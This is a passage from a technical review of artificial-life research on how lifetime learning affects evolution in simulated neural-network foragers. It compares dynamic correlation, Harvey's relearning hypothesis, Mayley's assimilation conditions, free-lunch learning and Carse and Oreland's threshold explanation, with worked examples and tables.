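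Only the 28 weights from the inputs to the hidden units contribute to the sum, because both tasks share them. Every other weight affects only the agent's moves or only its predictions, so one of its two slopes is zero.

The formula is an approximation that works best for small steps on smooth surfaces. The real fitness surface is uneven because the program rounds the action outputs to 0 or 1, so many small weight changes don't affect an agent's moves and a few change them abruptly. The formula therefore describes the trend over many learning steps better than it describes a single step.

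Lifetime fitness is the sum of F along the path:

Φ(w₀) = F(w₀) + F(w₁) + … + F(w_T₋₁)

Here w₀ is the set of innate weights, each later set follows from one more learning step, and T is the number of points in the life. Grimmer's model used a sum of the same form, but learning in that model increased the quantity being summed. Here learning improves a different quantity, so the later terms can be larger or smaller than the first. Selection favours starting weights that give a high Φ, which need not be the weights that give a high F(w₀).

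Writing ΔF₁ for the change in F at the first learning step, ΔF₂ for the change at the second, and so on, gives

Φ(w₀) = T·F(w₀) + (T − 1)·ΔF₁ + (T − 2)·ΔF₂ + … + ΔF_T₋₁

An early gain in foraging increases the food an agent eats in every later epoch, while a late loss reduces it only in the few epochs that remain. An agent that gains five tokens per epoch after the first of its 20 epochs eats 95 more tokens over its life. If it loses the same five tokens per epoch in the last two epochs, it eats ten fewer. Selection will therefore favor rapid improvement in youth even if it comes with a decline in old age.

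### A one-dimensional example

An agent with a single weight, x, is enough to show the effect. Suppose its foraging score is F = −x², which is highest at x = 0. Each learning step moves x a tenth of the way to 3, so x becomes x + 0.1(3 − x). This is gradient descent on the error E = ½(x − 3)² with a learning rate of 0.1.

Agent *a* starts at −0.5 and agent *b* at 0.5. They forage equally well at birth, and each life consists of four points.

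| Point in life | *a*: weight x | *a*: foraging F | *b*: weight x | *b*: foraging F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| After one step | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.75 | −0.56 |
| After two steps | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.98 | −0.95 |
| After three steps | 0.45 | −0.20 | 1.18 | −1.39 |
| Lifetime total | | −0.50 | | −3.15 |

Both agents learn by the same rule and get closer to 3 at every step. The foraging peak lies between agent *a*'s starting point and 3, so its foraging improves sharply at first and then declines once it has passed the peak, as the simulated foragers' did. Agent *b* is born already past the peak, so learning only takes it further away.

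Agent *a* also predicts worse than *b* at birth, since it starts 3.5 from the learning target and *b* starts 2.5 from it. Selecting for food still favours *a*, although selecting for good prediction would favour *b*.

The best starting point for a learner in this example is about −0.44, which gives a total of −0.49. A learner born exactly at the peak does worse, with a total of −1.08, because it spends the rest of its life moving away. Nolfi and Floreano argue that, similarly, where the foragers' fitness surface has a small peak, evolution will tend to select agents that start below the peak and spend as much of their lives as possible near the top while they follow the slope of the learning surface.

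In the same example, an agent that stayed at −0.5 all its life would score −1.00, so learning halves *a*'s shortfall. But an agent that stayed at 0 would score a perfect 0, which no learner can match. Dynamic correlation therefore explains why selection among learners produces agents that improve during life, but it doesn't show that a population of learners will eat more than a population of non-learners, which can settle on the peak and stay there.

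The best learners ate no more than the best non-learners, which suggests that learning did not take agents to good weights that mutation alone would rarely find, even with 56 weights instead of one.

### Sampling the weights around a parent

Parisi and Nolfi also argued, in a 1996 chapter quoted by Carse and Oreland, that learning allows evolution "to look into the future". The program chooses parents by the food they have eaten, but the next generation's success depends on what their offspring will eat. Mutation places those offspring at points around the parent in weight space. A parent that doesn't learn is scored at only one point, while a parent that learns moves through other points nearby, and its score includes the food it found there. If mutation can reach some of the same points, ranking parents by food also partly ranks them by how well their offspring are likely to do.

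How much information a parent's score carries about the effects of mutation depends on how far learning and mutation explore the same nearby weights, and in the foragers the overlap is small. Learning follows a single path, while the five mutations move an offspring in a random direction through 56 dimensions. With so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular path. Typically, only about a seventh of the mutation's length lies along the direction in which the parent learned, and half the time that part points the opposite way. Learning also does not change the 14 weights to the action outputs, so a parent's score contains no information about what happens when mutation changes them.

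Even without learning, evolution eliminates the line of a parent whose offspring all forage badly. The parent may be a top scorer itself, but it will have no grandchildren. At best, then, sampling by learning lets selection act against such a parent one generation earlier.

If sampling helped selection find regions of higher fitness, it should have improved the best agents too, as learning did in Hinton and Nowlan's model. Learning did not improve the best foragers, which counts against this form of the argument.

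Sampling could also reveal steep drops in fitness near a parent. An agent that eats well only within a narrow range of weights would eat less once learning moved it out of that range, so selection would favour an agent whose nearby weights also work well. Mutation would harm that agent's offspring less, which would raise the average fitness without raising the peak. Carse and Oreland later developed a similar explanation.

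### When learning hides differences between agents

The size of the benefit to each agent matters too. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, worked out when learning speeds up a population's climb towards higher fitness and when it slows it down. They divide an agent's fitness with learning by its fitness without learning:

g(x) = f_learn(x) / f(x)

Here x is an inherited trait, and g is the proportional gain from learning. If g is larger for agents with better inherited traits, learning exaggerates the differences between agents and speeds up evolution. If g is larger for agents with worse traits, learning hides the differences and slows evolution down.

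A model by Papaj, which Paenke and colleagues analyse, shows how strongly learning can hide inherited differences from selection. Simulated insects inherit a response to a plant, between 0 and 1, and learning moves it towards the ideal value of 1. At the learning rate and lifespan that Paenke and colleagues plot, their formulas give an insect born with a response of 0.2 a fitness of 0.36 without learning and 0.98 with it. For an insect born at 0.8, learning raises fitness from 0.96 to just under 1. Learning raises the average fitness of the two from 0.66 to 0.99, but leaves almost no difference between them for selection to act on.

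Even when fruit flies learned exactly what selection rewarded, learning sped up their evolution in one case and slowed it in another. In an experiment by Mery and Kawecki that Paenke and colleagues reanalyse, flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple, and the experimenters bred only from the eggs on one of the fruits. Some populations could first learn to avoid the other fruit, because the experimenters had made it taste bitter. When the experimenters bred from eggs on pineapple, the innate preference for pineapple rose from 42 per cent to 55 per cent over 23 generations with learning, but only to 48 per cent without. When they bred from eggs on orange, the innate preference for orange rose from 58 per cent to 66 per cent with learning and to 72 per cent without.

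In the simulations, average foraging performance rose while peak performance stayed the same, as would happen if the worst foragers gained the most from learning to predict. Inman Harvey explained the gain this way in his objection to Nolfi, Elman and Parisi. He argued that mutated agents recovered some of their lost ability as they learned.

The mathematics does not apply exactly to the foragers, though. Paenke and colleagues assume that agents reproduce in proportion to their fitness, while the foragers' program selects the top 20 to reproduce. They also assume that agents with better innate traits remain fitter after learning. When the learning task differs from the selection task, learning can reverse that ranking. In the one-dimensional example, an agent born at 0 beats *a* if neither learns and loses to *a* if both do. Learning then changes which innate weights selection favours, as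 well as how quickly they spread.

### Why the learned gain did not become innate

Evolved foragers performed worse at birth than they did after a little learning, so genetic assimilation was incomplete. In *No Pain, No Gain*, Mayley (1996) identified two conditions for assimilation: learning must have some disadvantage for the learner, and mutation must be able to reproduce what learning achieves.

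Suppose an agent is born with behaviour I and learns a better behaviour, J. Its fitness is

f(I) + B − C

where f(I) is the fitness it would have without learning, B is the benefit of changing to J, and C is the cost of learning. The benefit is the difference between the two behaviours, f(J) − f(I), so the learner's fitness comes to f(J) − C. An agent born with J gets f(J) in full. The advantage of being born with the behaviour is therefore exactly C, however large the benefit of the behaviour itself. If learning is free, selection has no reason to prefer agents that don't need it.

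Learning can use energy, take time during which the learner performs badly, or lead to harmful mistakes. The foragers lose only the food that they fail to eat while their weights are still poor. Training each agent before scoring it would remove even this loss.

Mayley tested the argument on populations of 100 agents whose behaviour was a string of 20 zeros and ones. Fitness was the number of ones, and learning could correct a single digit. In one version learning carried no penalty, and in another an agent that used it lost half a point of fitness. After 100 generations, about 90 per cent of the agents were born with the perfect string when learning was penalised. Without the penalty, only about 15 per cent were, which is roughly what mutation alone would produce.

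In those runs the genes were a direct copy of the behaviour, so a mutation could make the same change as a learning step. Mayley then changed this so that the behaviour copied the genes only if they contained an even number of ones. If the number was odd, every digit was reversed. With strings of four digits, an agent with the genes 1000 behaves as 0111 and needs to learn only one digit to reach 1111. But the genes that produce 1111 are 1111, three mutations away from 1000, and the genes in between produce worse behaviour. With strings of 20 digits, populations never reached the best string, and agents continued to rely on learning whether or not it carried a fitness penalty.

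Mayley calls the missing property neighbourhood correlation: behaviours that are close together for learning must have genes that are close together for mutation. Nolfi and Floreano report from a later version of the work that assimilation increases with both this correlation and the cost of learning. (In discussing the foragers they write that assimilation is "inversely proportional" to the correlation, but this must be a slip, because it contradicts their own summary of Mayley.)

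Nolfi and Floreano say that assimilation in the foragers is incomplete because learning is quick and because mutation can't easily reproduce learned changes. These two reasons match Mayley's two conditions. The foragers' genes are the same weights that learning changes, so genetic and learned changes correspond more closely than in Mayley's scrambled strings, but a rough calculation shows that this helps little. Suppose that learning has changed all 28 weights that feed the hidden units. Only about one offspring in a thousand would have all five of its mutations on those weights and in the same directions as learning. Even that offspring would have only part of the learned change, which might be useless without the rest.

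The foragers also break two of Mayley's assumptions, because they learn a different task from the one that selection rewards and they keep learning after they have the right behaviour. An agent born with the best weights its parent reached would therefore go on learning and could move away from those weights. If it loses an amount of food D in this way, its fitness is f(J) − D, and selection favours assimilation only if D is smaller than the cost of learning, C. In the one-dimensional example, C is 0.50 for agent *a*, while D is 1.08 for an agent born at the peak. Selection would therefore work against assimilation there, even if C were a good deal larger and a single mutation could take *a*'s offspring straight to the peak.

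An experimenter could test how much continued learning keeps the foraging skill from becoming innate by adding a gene for the learning rate. If continued learning is the obstacle, evolution should lower the rate as newborn agents get better at foraging, and more of the skill should then become innate. If the rate fell and agents still started life well below their later level, the more likely cause would be that learned changes are hard to reproduce by mutation.

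## Is the gain only a recovery from mutation?

Inman Harvey of the University of Sussex thought that the foragers' higher average had little to do with prediction. He made the case in *Relearning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (1996) and extended it in *Is There Another New Factor in Evolution?* (1997). In his view, mutation makes most agents worse foragers than their parents, and training them on almost any other task temporarily repairs part of the damage. He called this effect relearning. When a network's weights have been disturbed from good values, training it on something else moves them partly back.

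The argument starts from the severe selection, which soon leaves a population of close relatives. Two offspring of the same parent differ in at most ten of their 56 weights. In weight space, the population is roughly a small cluster around one good point, and mutation scatters it again every generation.

Most of the scattered agents forage worse than their parents did. Learning to predict then moves each of them towards weights that predict well. According to Harvey, this brings many of them closer to the good point for a time, even if the task has nothing to do with food.

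This explanation fits the results well. The best agents have little damage to recover from, so learning raises the average without raising the peak. The first generations don't improve during life because random networks have no good point nearby to return to. Foraging declines late because training continues after an agent is closest to the good point.

### The circle diagram

Harvey had already worked out the geometry with James Stone, a colleague at Sussex, in *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1995). They asked when training a network on a new task improves its performance on an old task it has partly forgotten.

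Suppose that weight space has only two dimensions, so that we can draw it. Point A is the set of weights that performs the old task perfectly. Some disturbance moves the network from A to B, which lies on a circle of radius r around A. Training on the new task then moves the network in a straight line from B towards C, the set of weights that performs the new task perfectly. Harvey and Stone assume that performance on the old task gets worse as the network gets further from A, so the network recovers if its path enters the circle.

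If C lies inside the circle, the network always recovers at first. If C lies outside, the two lines from C that just touch the circle meet it at points P and Q, which divide it into a shorter arc facing C and a longer arc on the far side. A network that starts on the shorter arc moves away from A immediately as it heads for C, while one that starts on the longer arc cuts through the circle and gets closer to A before moving away. The disturbance is equally likely to put B anywhere on the circle, so the chance of some recovery is always better than half.

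In more dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere or hypersphere, and the part of it that faces C takes up a smaller share of the surface. If D is the distance from A to C and θ is the angle whose cosine is r/D, Harvey and Stone show that in n dimensions this share is

R = ∫₀^θ sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ ÷ ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ

R is the probability that training on C does not bring the network closer to A. Calculating R for two distances gives the following values.

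| Dimensions | No recovery if D = 3r | No recovery if D = 10r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 47% |
| 3 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 16% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 24% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.08% |

Two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the points A, B and C form a triangle with roughly a right angle at A. The network moves along the longest side, from B to C, so it first gets closer to A and then further away.

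The same triangle shows how much the network can recover. The closest it can get to A is rD/√(r² + D²). If C is three times as far from A as B is, the distance to A falls by at most 5 per cent, and if C is ten times as far, by at most half a per cent. High dimensionality therefore makes recovery common but not large. Harvey's explanation requires it to be both, because a rise in the average depends on how many mutants gain and how much each one gains.

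### Recovering old associations by learning unrelated ones

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski found that when a network had partly forgotten a set of associations, retraining it on some of them also improved its performance on the rest. Harvey and Stone later tested whether training such a network only on new associations would also improve its performance on the old ones.

Harvey and Stone used networks with ten inputs, 100 hidden units, ten outputs and 2,000 weights. For the old task, the network learned 100 pairs of ten-digit binary strings over 1,300 rounds of training, so that it would produce the second string of a pair when given the first. In the first experiment, they disturbed the weights by training the network on five new pairs for 400 rounds, which moved the weights a distance of about 7. They then trained it on five further pairs for 50 rounds, checking its performance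 on the original 100 after each round. They had 20 sets of five pairs and tried every combination of one set for the disturbance and a different set for the final training, which gave 380 runs.

After one round of the final training, the network had improved on the old pairs in 241 of the 380 runs, or 63 per cent. After the fifth round, the proportion fell below half.

The second experiment disturbed the weights by adding a random change of length 7 instead of training the network on new pairs. Of the 380 runs, 248 (65 per cent) had improved after the first round, and the proportion stayed above half for all 50 rounds. This disturbance is closer to what happens to the foragers, because mutation also changes their weights at random.

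The results support Harvey's view that unrelated training can restore a lost skill, but the effect was much weaker than expected from the geometry. With 2,000 weights, the formula gives a failure rate of 35 per cent only if C is more than 100 times as far from A as B is. That is hard to believe when 400 rounds of training on five pairs moved the weights by only 7. Harvey and Stone blame the mismatch on their simplified assumptions. For example, training doesn't follow a straight line, and many different sets of weights may perform the new task perfectly. A network tends to move towards the nearest of them, so C depends on where the network starts.

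The 380 runs are also weaker evidence than 380 separate networks would be, since they all started from the same trained network. Harvey and Stone report how many runs improved but not by how much. If the losses were larger than the gains, average performance could have fallen even if most runs improved.

Hinton suggested that the improvement might have another cause, related to the statistical result called James–Stein shrinkage. When estimating many quantities at once, pulling all the estimates towards a common value can reduce the total squared error, even though it biases them. Training on new pairs might similarly make a network's outputs less extreme, which would reduce its squared error on the old pairs without returning its weights to their old values. If so, the recovery might not carry over to the foragers, because their food intake depends on which side of 0.5 each action output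 falls, and making an output less extreme doesn't improve the action.

Harvey and Stone's title comes from an analogy they warn readers not to take too literally. A student who has forgotten some French before an exam could improve by taking up unicycling, but only if French and unicycling used the same connections in the brain. In the foragers, foraging and prediction share the 28 weights into the hidden units. But on average, a third of the mutations that can affect a newborn's foraging fall on the 14 weights to the action outputs, where learning can't reverse them. At best, changes elsewhere in the network could compensate for them.

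### A model with nothing but two targets

In his 1997 paper, Harvey removed the grid, the food and the network. As Carse and Oreland describe his model, each individual is a list of 50 numbers, G. Selection favours individuals that end up close to a fixed target list, E. During its life, each individual takes a single learning step towards a different target, L:

G′ = G + d(L − G)

Here d is the fraction of the way to L that the individual moves, and its score depends on the distance from G′ to E. Harvey used selection and mutation settings similar to those of the foragers and found a very similar result. Populations that took the learning step did better on average than those that did not. One task is to be near L and the other is to be near E, so the result can't depend on any understanding of the world that the two tasks share.

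We can work out when the learning step helps a mutant. Suppose that the mutant is at distance r from E, that L is at distance D from E, and that the two directions are perpendicular, as unrelated directions in 50 dimensions nearly are. The step leaves the mutant with 1 − d of its original displacement from E and adds d times the displacement of L. By Pythagoras' theorem, its new distance from E is given by

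|G′ − E|² = (1 − d)²r² + d²D²

The step helps if this is less than r². Expanding the square and cancelling r² gives

d < 2r² / (r² + D²)

With r = 1 and D = 3, learning helps if d is below 0.2. A step of d = 0.1 gives a squared distance from E of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, so the distance falls from 1 to about 0.95. No other step brings the mutant closer to E. A step of d = 0.3 goes too far and leaves the mutant 1.14 from E, further than if it had not learned.

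Harvey named the effect "Another New Factor". Carse and Oreland report that he expected it where mutations are fairly large, learning is limited and the genes are real numbers. The first two conditions follow from the formula. If the mutant starts 0.1 from E instead of 1, the limit on d drops from 0.2 to about 0.002. An individual born at E can only move away from it by learning, and with d = 0.1 it ends up 0.3 away.

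As in the earlier one-dimensional example, the best starting point for a learner is therefore not the peak itself. Here it is the list that the learning step takes exactly to E:

G* = (E − dL) / (1 − d), measured with any fixed origin

In the example, G* is a third of a unit from E, on the side away from L. If mutation adds a change m to G*, the learning step takes the mutant to E + (1 − d)m. With d = 0.1, the mutant ends up 10 per cent closer to E than a non-learner moved from E by the same mutation. This holds for any direction of mutation and any distance to L.

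Learning thus reduces the average damage from mutation by 5 per cent if the population stays at E, and by 10 per cent if it evolves to G*. The first gain comes entirely from relearning. The second also depends on selection having moved the population to starting points from which learning leads to high fitness, which is the idea behind dynamic correlation. Harvey's model proves that the learning task can be unrelated to the selection task, but its higher average doesn't show that relearning is the only cause.

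### Free-lunch learning

Stone later studied the narrower kind of recovery, in which a network relearns part of what it has forgotten and gets the rest back without practice. He called this free-lunch learning, and in 2001 he and two colleagues reported it in people. Their participants learned the letter positions on a non-standard keyboard. After they had forgotten some of them, relearning a few positions also brought back others that they had not practised again.

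Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that this recovery follows from the way neural networks store associations. Each association is spread across many weights that it shares with other associations, so correcting the weights for one also affects the others. The proof applies to linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and shows that the probability of recovery rises towards 1 as the number of weights grows. They also show that free-lunch learning differs from ordinary generalisation, in which a network applies what it has learned to new cases.

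The geometry of free-lunch learning is more favourable to recovery than that of Harvey's unrelated tasks. Many sets of weights give correct answers for the relearned associations, including the original weights. In a linear network, these sets form a flat region of weight space, and learning moves the network to the nearest point in that region, so it can never end up further from the original weights than it started. If a network with 20 weights relearns ten associations after a random disturbance, its squared distance from the original weights halves on average, so the distance itself falls by about 29 per cent. In Harvey's example, the distance fell by only 5 per cent, and further learning would have increased it again.

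To see whether evolution could make use of this, Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, bred populations of 1,000 linear networks with 20 weights each. A skill consisted of 20 associations, split into two halves. Networks learned only one half during their lives, but their fitness depended on both. Performance after learning counted most, and errors at birth had a weight of only 0.05. An output that missed its target by much more than 0.1 counted as a complete failure.

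Stone compared these populations with two others. In one, he chose the inputs so that learning the first half could not affect performance on the second, which ruled out free-lunch learning. In the other, the networks did not learn at all. He ran each version ten times.

With free-lunch learning, the error on the half of the skill that the networks never practised fell to about zero within 30 generations. Without it, networks that learned took about 60 generations to bring the same error below 1, and networks that did not learn improved most slowly. Free-lunch learning also sped up genetic assimilation, since the networks performed better at birth on both halves.

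Evolution had produced newborn networks whose weights resembled those of a network that had learned the whole skill and then forgotten it, although none of their ancestors had done so. Stone explains that from certain starting weights, learning one half of the skill leads to perfect performance on both halves, and selection favours networks born near those weights. These results support part of each explanation of the foragers. The recovery has the kind of geometry that Harvey described, but it became so effective only because selection had shaped the starting weights.

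However, the simulations do not closely match the foragers. Half of a network's fitness depended on the task it learned, whereas the foragers got no credit for predicting well. A single set of weights could also perform both of the network's tasks perfectly, which is not guaranteed for prediction and foraging.

Stone called Harvey's critique "cogent" and took it to mean that learning in general speeds up evolution. To test this, he gave the networks a new, random set of associations to learn in every generation. They evolved more slowly than in the other three versions, including the one without learning. This shows that not just any learning would have produced Stone's results, but it is a poor test of Harvey's explanation of the foragers' gain. Stone's mutations left little damage to repair, because they altered one weight in 20 on average, usually by less than 0.1. The networks also learned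 their associations completely. Under Harvey's condition, small mutations combined with a lot of learning should do harm, as happened here.

### A prediction about agents that never evolved with learning

If relearning explains the foragers' gain, it should matter only that a mutant's parent had good weights, not how the parent got them. Harvey drew this conclusion himself, in a passage that Nolfi and Floreano quote. He imagined replacing the best evolved forager with a network that a teacher had trained by backpropagation to find food. If this network's weights were then disturbed, he expected it to respond to learning much as a mutated forager does.

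An experimenter can test this without a teacher by taking good foragers from populations that evolved without learning. Each forager produces many mutated copies, and each copy lives once with learning switched off and once with it on. If Harvey is right, the copies should eat more on average when they learn to predict. Dynamic correlation gives no reason to expect this, because selection never acted on how learning affected foraging in these agents' ancestors.

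The experimenter has to test the mutated copies, because testing the unmutated parents would not distinguish between the two explanations. A parent that already has good weights has no damage to recover from, so learning should make it a worse forager under either explanation.

The amount of learning also matters. According to Harvey's geometric argument, a mutant should improve early in life but lose that gain if it trains for too long, and 5,000 learning steps may be too many. Carse and Oreland later found that learning lowered the average lifetime food total of such mutants, contrary to Harvey's prediction, but a lifetime total could hide a brief early improvement. Counting the food eaten in each epoch would reveal any such improvement.

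## Which explanation do the later experiments support?

Learning to predict helps mutated foragers only if their ancestors also evolved with learning. Nolfi found evidence for this in 1999, and so did Carse and Oreland in 2000. Their paper doesn't cite Nolfi's test. Both results contradict Harvey's claim that relearning should help any good forager whose weights have been disturbed. But Carse and Oreland also found that learning raised average fitness only by reducing the harm from mutation, which the original explanation did not predict. They proposed a third explanation, based on how the program turns a network's outputs into actions.

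### Learning for the first time

Nolfi took agents from successive generations of populations that had evolved without learning and let them learn to predict for the first time. Their networks had the same structure as those of the learning agents, and the program had mutated their weights in the usual way. If Harvey was right, they should have eaten more on average. Nolfi and Floreano report that they ate significantly less, but don't say how much less.

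Nolfi concluded that the foragers' gain can only come from an interaction between learning and evolution, as the 1994 paper had proposed. The result shows that the agents' evolutionary history matters. But it doesn't rule out a role for mutation, because we can't tell from agents that have never evolved with learning how learning raises the average in populations that have. Learning might still repair damage from mutation, but only in agents that have evolved with learning.

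### Parents and their mutated offspring

Carse and Oreland averaged the scores of the 20 agents that became parents in each generation, to separate the effect of learning on parents from its effect on their mutated offspring. Each parent leaves five copies, so this average is also roughly what the next generation would score without mutation.

The parents, which were the top 20 agents, had virtually the same average with and without learning throughout the 50 generations. The populations differed only after mutation, and the whole difference must come from the other 80 agents. For the average of all 100 agents to rise by 40 tokens, for example, those 80 would have to eat 50 more tokens each.

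This result rules out the strongest reading of the 1994 paper, that learning guides evolution towards better foragers. If learning had done this, the parents would have improved too. The result also limits what dynamic correlation can explain. Selection may well favour agents whose foraging improves as they learn, but the selected agents ate no more over their lives than the parents in populations without learning.

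Relearning looked like the natural explanation at this point. Carse and Oreland mentioned it as a possibility, then tested it on individual agents.

### The best foragers with learning on and off

Carse and Oreland took the best agent from the final generation of each run, which gave them 20 elite agents that had evolved with learning and 20 without it. They tested each one with learning switched on and with it switched off. They also made 2,000 mutants of each agent, 80,000 in all, and averaged the mutants' scores. One test in each condition was enough for an unmutated agent, because repeating the test changed its score little.

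The table gives the average number of tokens eaten in a lifetime, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Agents tested | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|
| Elite agents evolved without learning | 674 (83) | 242 (150) |
| Mutants of those agents | 351 (62) | 192 (96) |
| Elite agents evolved with learning | 490 (137) | 646 (93) |
| Mutants of those agents | 315 (66) | 406 (57) |

The original result appears when each group is tested in the conditions under which it evolved. The elite agents that evolved without learning ate 674 tokens, and those that evolved with it ate 646. With 20 agents in each group, this gap of 28 is about one standard error, so the elite scores are effectively equal. Mutants of the first group ate 351 tokens and mutants of the second ate 406, a gap of 55, or nearly three standard errors. Mutation reduced the number of tokens eaten by 48 per cent in the first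 group and 37 per cent in the second.

Harvey's prediction concerns the mutants of agents that evolved without learning. These mutants ate 351 tokens with learning off and 192 with it on, so learning reduced their food intake by nearly half. Carse and Oreland accept that relearning occurs in other settings, such as the networks that Harvey and Stone trained on unrelated associations, but they found no sign of it here.

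The unmutated agents provide the best evidence for dynamic correlation. The same learning rule raised food intake from 490 to 646 tokens in agents that had evolved with learning, and cut it from 674 to 242 in agents that had not. With only their innate weights, the agents that had evolved with learning foraged much worse than the others. Their populations had come to depend on learning, and most of what they gained from it made up for this worse start.

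The mutants had come to depend on learning too. With learning off, mutants from the learning populations ate 315 tokens, slightly fewer than the 351 eaten by the other mutants. They had an advantage only when they learned during their own lives, so it can't come only from inheriting weights that tolerate mutation better.

The unmutated agents from these populations also gained more from learning than their mutants did, 156 tokens compared with 91. If learning only repaired mutations, the unmutated agents would not have benefited.

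Harvey could still object that learning was unusually disruptive at first for the agents from the non-learning populations. Their 14 weights to the prediction outputs had never affected their behaviour, so mutations had accumulated in them without selection. Over 50 generations, each weight would have mutated four or five times on average. If every change between −1 and +1 is equally likely, the weights would typically have drifted by a little over 1. Larger prediction weights make learning change the shared weights more, because backpropagation multiplies the prediction error by the prediction weights when it adjusts the connections into the hidden units.

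A network trained by a teacher to find food, as in Harvey's example, would not have drifted this way. An experimenter could replace the drifted weights with small random ones, or lower the learning rate, and repeat the test. If the mutants then ate more with learning on, relearning would be a real effect in the foragers, but too weak to last through the amount of learning they normally do.

### A changed prediction task

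Carse and Oreland also trained mutants of the agents that had evolved with learning on a slightly different task. The mutants' ancestors had learned to predict the clockwise angle to the nearest food. The mutants had to predict the anticlockwise angle, although their inputs still gave the clockwise one. This training made them eat less, whereas it should have helped them too if relearning works with almost any task.

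This barely changed what the agents had to know. If s is the clockwise angle as a fraction of a full turn, the anticlockwise angle is 1 − s. Similarly, reversing the sign of a logistic unit's summed input changes its output from p to 1 − p. An agent that predicted the clockwise angle perfectly could therefore predict the anticlockwise one by reversing the signs of the seven weights to the unit that outputs the angle, without changing its hidden units.

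But the new task can have a very different effect on the hidden units while the agent is learning. Suppose that a newborn agent's angle output is 0.5 and the clockwise angle is 0.2. On the old task, the prediction is 0.3 too high. On the new task, the correct answer is 0.8, so the same prediction is 0.3 too low. Backpropagation then changes the weights into the hidden units by the same amount as before, but in the opposite direction. (The distance output is unaffected, so only part of the total change is reversed.)

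The experiment also counts against the idea that predicting helps simply because it teaches the agent how its movements change the position of the food, since both versions of the task teach the same geometry. For these mutants, the direction in which learning moved the shared weights mattered more, and selection had adapted their ancestors to one direction.

The mutants were given the new task only after 50 generations of evolution with the old one, so their failure doesn't show that a population would do badly if it had evolved with the anticlockwise task from the start. Selection could then have favoured weights suited to that task.

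### Outputs close to the threshold

Carse and Oreland rejected both existing explanations as insufficient and looked for the cause in the rounding of the action outputs at the 0.5 threshold. An agent with outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 turns left, but if a small change in the weights makes them 0.49 and 0.51, it turns right.

Carse and Oreland therefore picture the fitness surface as flat plateaus of high fitness and plains of low fitness, with steep cliffs between them.

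An agent that doesn't learn can get a top score even if a small change to its weights would sharply lower its fitness, but many of its mutated copies will then score badly. Learning also changes the weights, so an agent that learns may lower its own score in the same way. Selection among learners should therefore favour agents whose starting weights are further from these sharp drops. This would raise average fitness without raising peak fitness, and the prediction task would matter mainly because it changes the weights.

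Carse and Oreland looked for evidence in the 40 elite agents. At every action, they measured how far each of the two action outputs was from 0.5, then added up the distances over the agent's 5,000 actions. The total averaged 2,094 for agents that evolved without learning and 2,375 for those that evolved with it, with standard deviations of 406 and 357. The difference was statistically significant at the 95 per cent level.

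These totals cover 10,000 outputs, so the average distance per output was 0.21 without learning and 0.24 with it. A typical output was therefore about 0.71 (or 0.29) without learning and 0.74 (or 0.26) with it. The difference is modest, and the two groups overlap a good deal.

They then took whichever of an agent's two outputs stayed nearer to the threshold and compared its total distance from the threshold with how much food the agent's mutants lost. Mutants tended to lose less food when this distance was greater. The correlation was −0.89 among agents that had evolved without learning and −0.60 among those that had evolved with it. Squaring these correlations shows that distance is associated with 79 per cent of the variation in losses in the first group and 36 per cent in the second.

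The first correlation is strong for 20 agents, and it is good evidence that outputs near the threshold are related to fragility. But it comes from the agents that never learned. In the learning populations, where the explanation is supposed to apply, distance from the threshold accounts for much less of the variation in how much the agents' mutants lose. Something else must also influence that loss, possibly how well each mutant recovers while it learns.

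A correlation between distance and losses also doesn't prove that distance protects an agent. Agents with larger weights tend to have outputs further from 0.5, and a mutation of at most 1 disturbs a large weight less than a small one. Weight size alone could therefore produce the correlation. Carse and Oreland also measured the learning group with learning switched on, so the higher total of 2,375 describes outputs produced by weights that were changing throughout life and doesn't measure what the agents inherited.

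Distance from the threshold is also an imperfect measure of how close an agent is to a cliff. Suppose we double all 14 weights to the action outputs, along with any biases on those outputs. The sums at these outputs double, so the outputs move away from 0.5, but none crosses the threshold and the agent's behaviour stays the same. When learning changes the hidden activations, the effect on the sums also doubles, so the agent is no safer than before. It would eat the same food over its life with or without the doubling, so selection could not favour either version based on their own scores.

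Doubling the action weights would still help the agent's offspring, because mutations to those weights have a fixed size and would be smaller relative to the weights. So an agent can be well protected against some mutations without being any further from the cliffs that learning might reveal. An experimenter could test the explanation by doubling the action weights of the elite agents and mutating them again. If their mutants lost much less food than before, the measured distances would partly reflect weight size, which learning cannot directly penalise.

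Carse and Oreland also followed the distance from the threshold in whole populations for 200 generations. The distance started at about the same level with and without learning, fell to around 200 in the first few generations, and then rose. It rose in both conditions, since selection can favour resistance to mutation even without learning. The rise was faster in the learning populations, so learning appears to speed up the evolution of this resistance.

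In the conference paper, Carse and Oreland call their proposal tentative and say it needs further testing. Later in 2000 they published a journal article that shares its main title, *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, with Keesing and Stork's earlier paper. The article again concludes that neither dynamic correlation nor relearning can fully explain the results.

The threshold explanation also doesn't fully account for their table. If learning helped only by removing fragile agents from the population, the mutants should keep most of their advantage when learning is switched off. Instead, they ate 315 tokens without learning, fewer than the 351 eaten by mutants of agents that evolved without it. They did lose a smaller share of their parents' food, 36 per cent against 48, but their parents also ate less. The threshold may well contribute to the higher average, but the mutants' own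 learning must too.

### Combining displacement and recovery

Neither dynamic correlation nor relearning is a complete explanation, but they can work together. Harvey's 1997 model, in which each individual is a list of numbers, is simple enough to show how. The calculation below is reconstructed from that model, and neither Harvey nor Carse and Oreland present it as an explanation of the foragers.

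In the model, an individual learns by moving a fraction d of the way to a target, L. Selection therefore favours individuals born at G* = (E − dL) / (1 − d), the point from which learning leads to the best list, E. A mutant born at G* + m ends up at E + (1 − d)m after learning, so learning reduces the damage from the mutation by the fraction d. A population that never learns settles on E, and its mutants keep the full damage.

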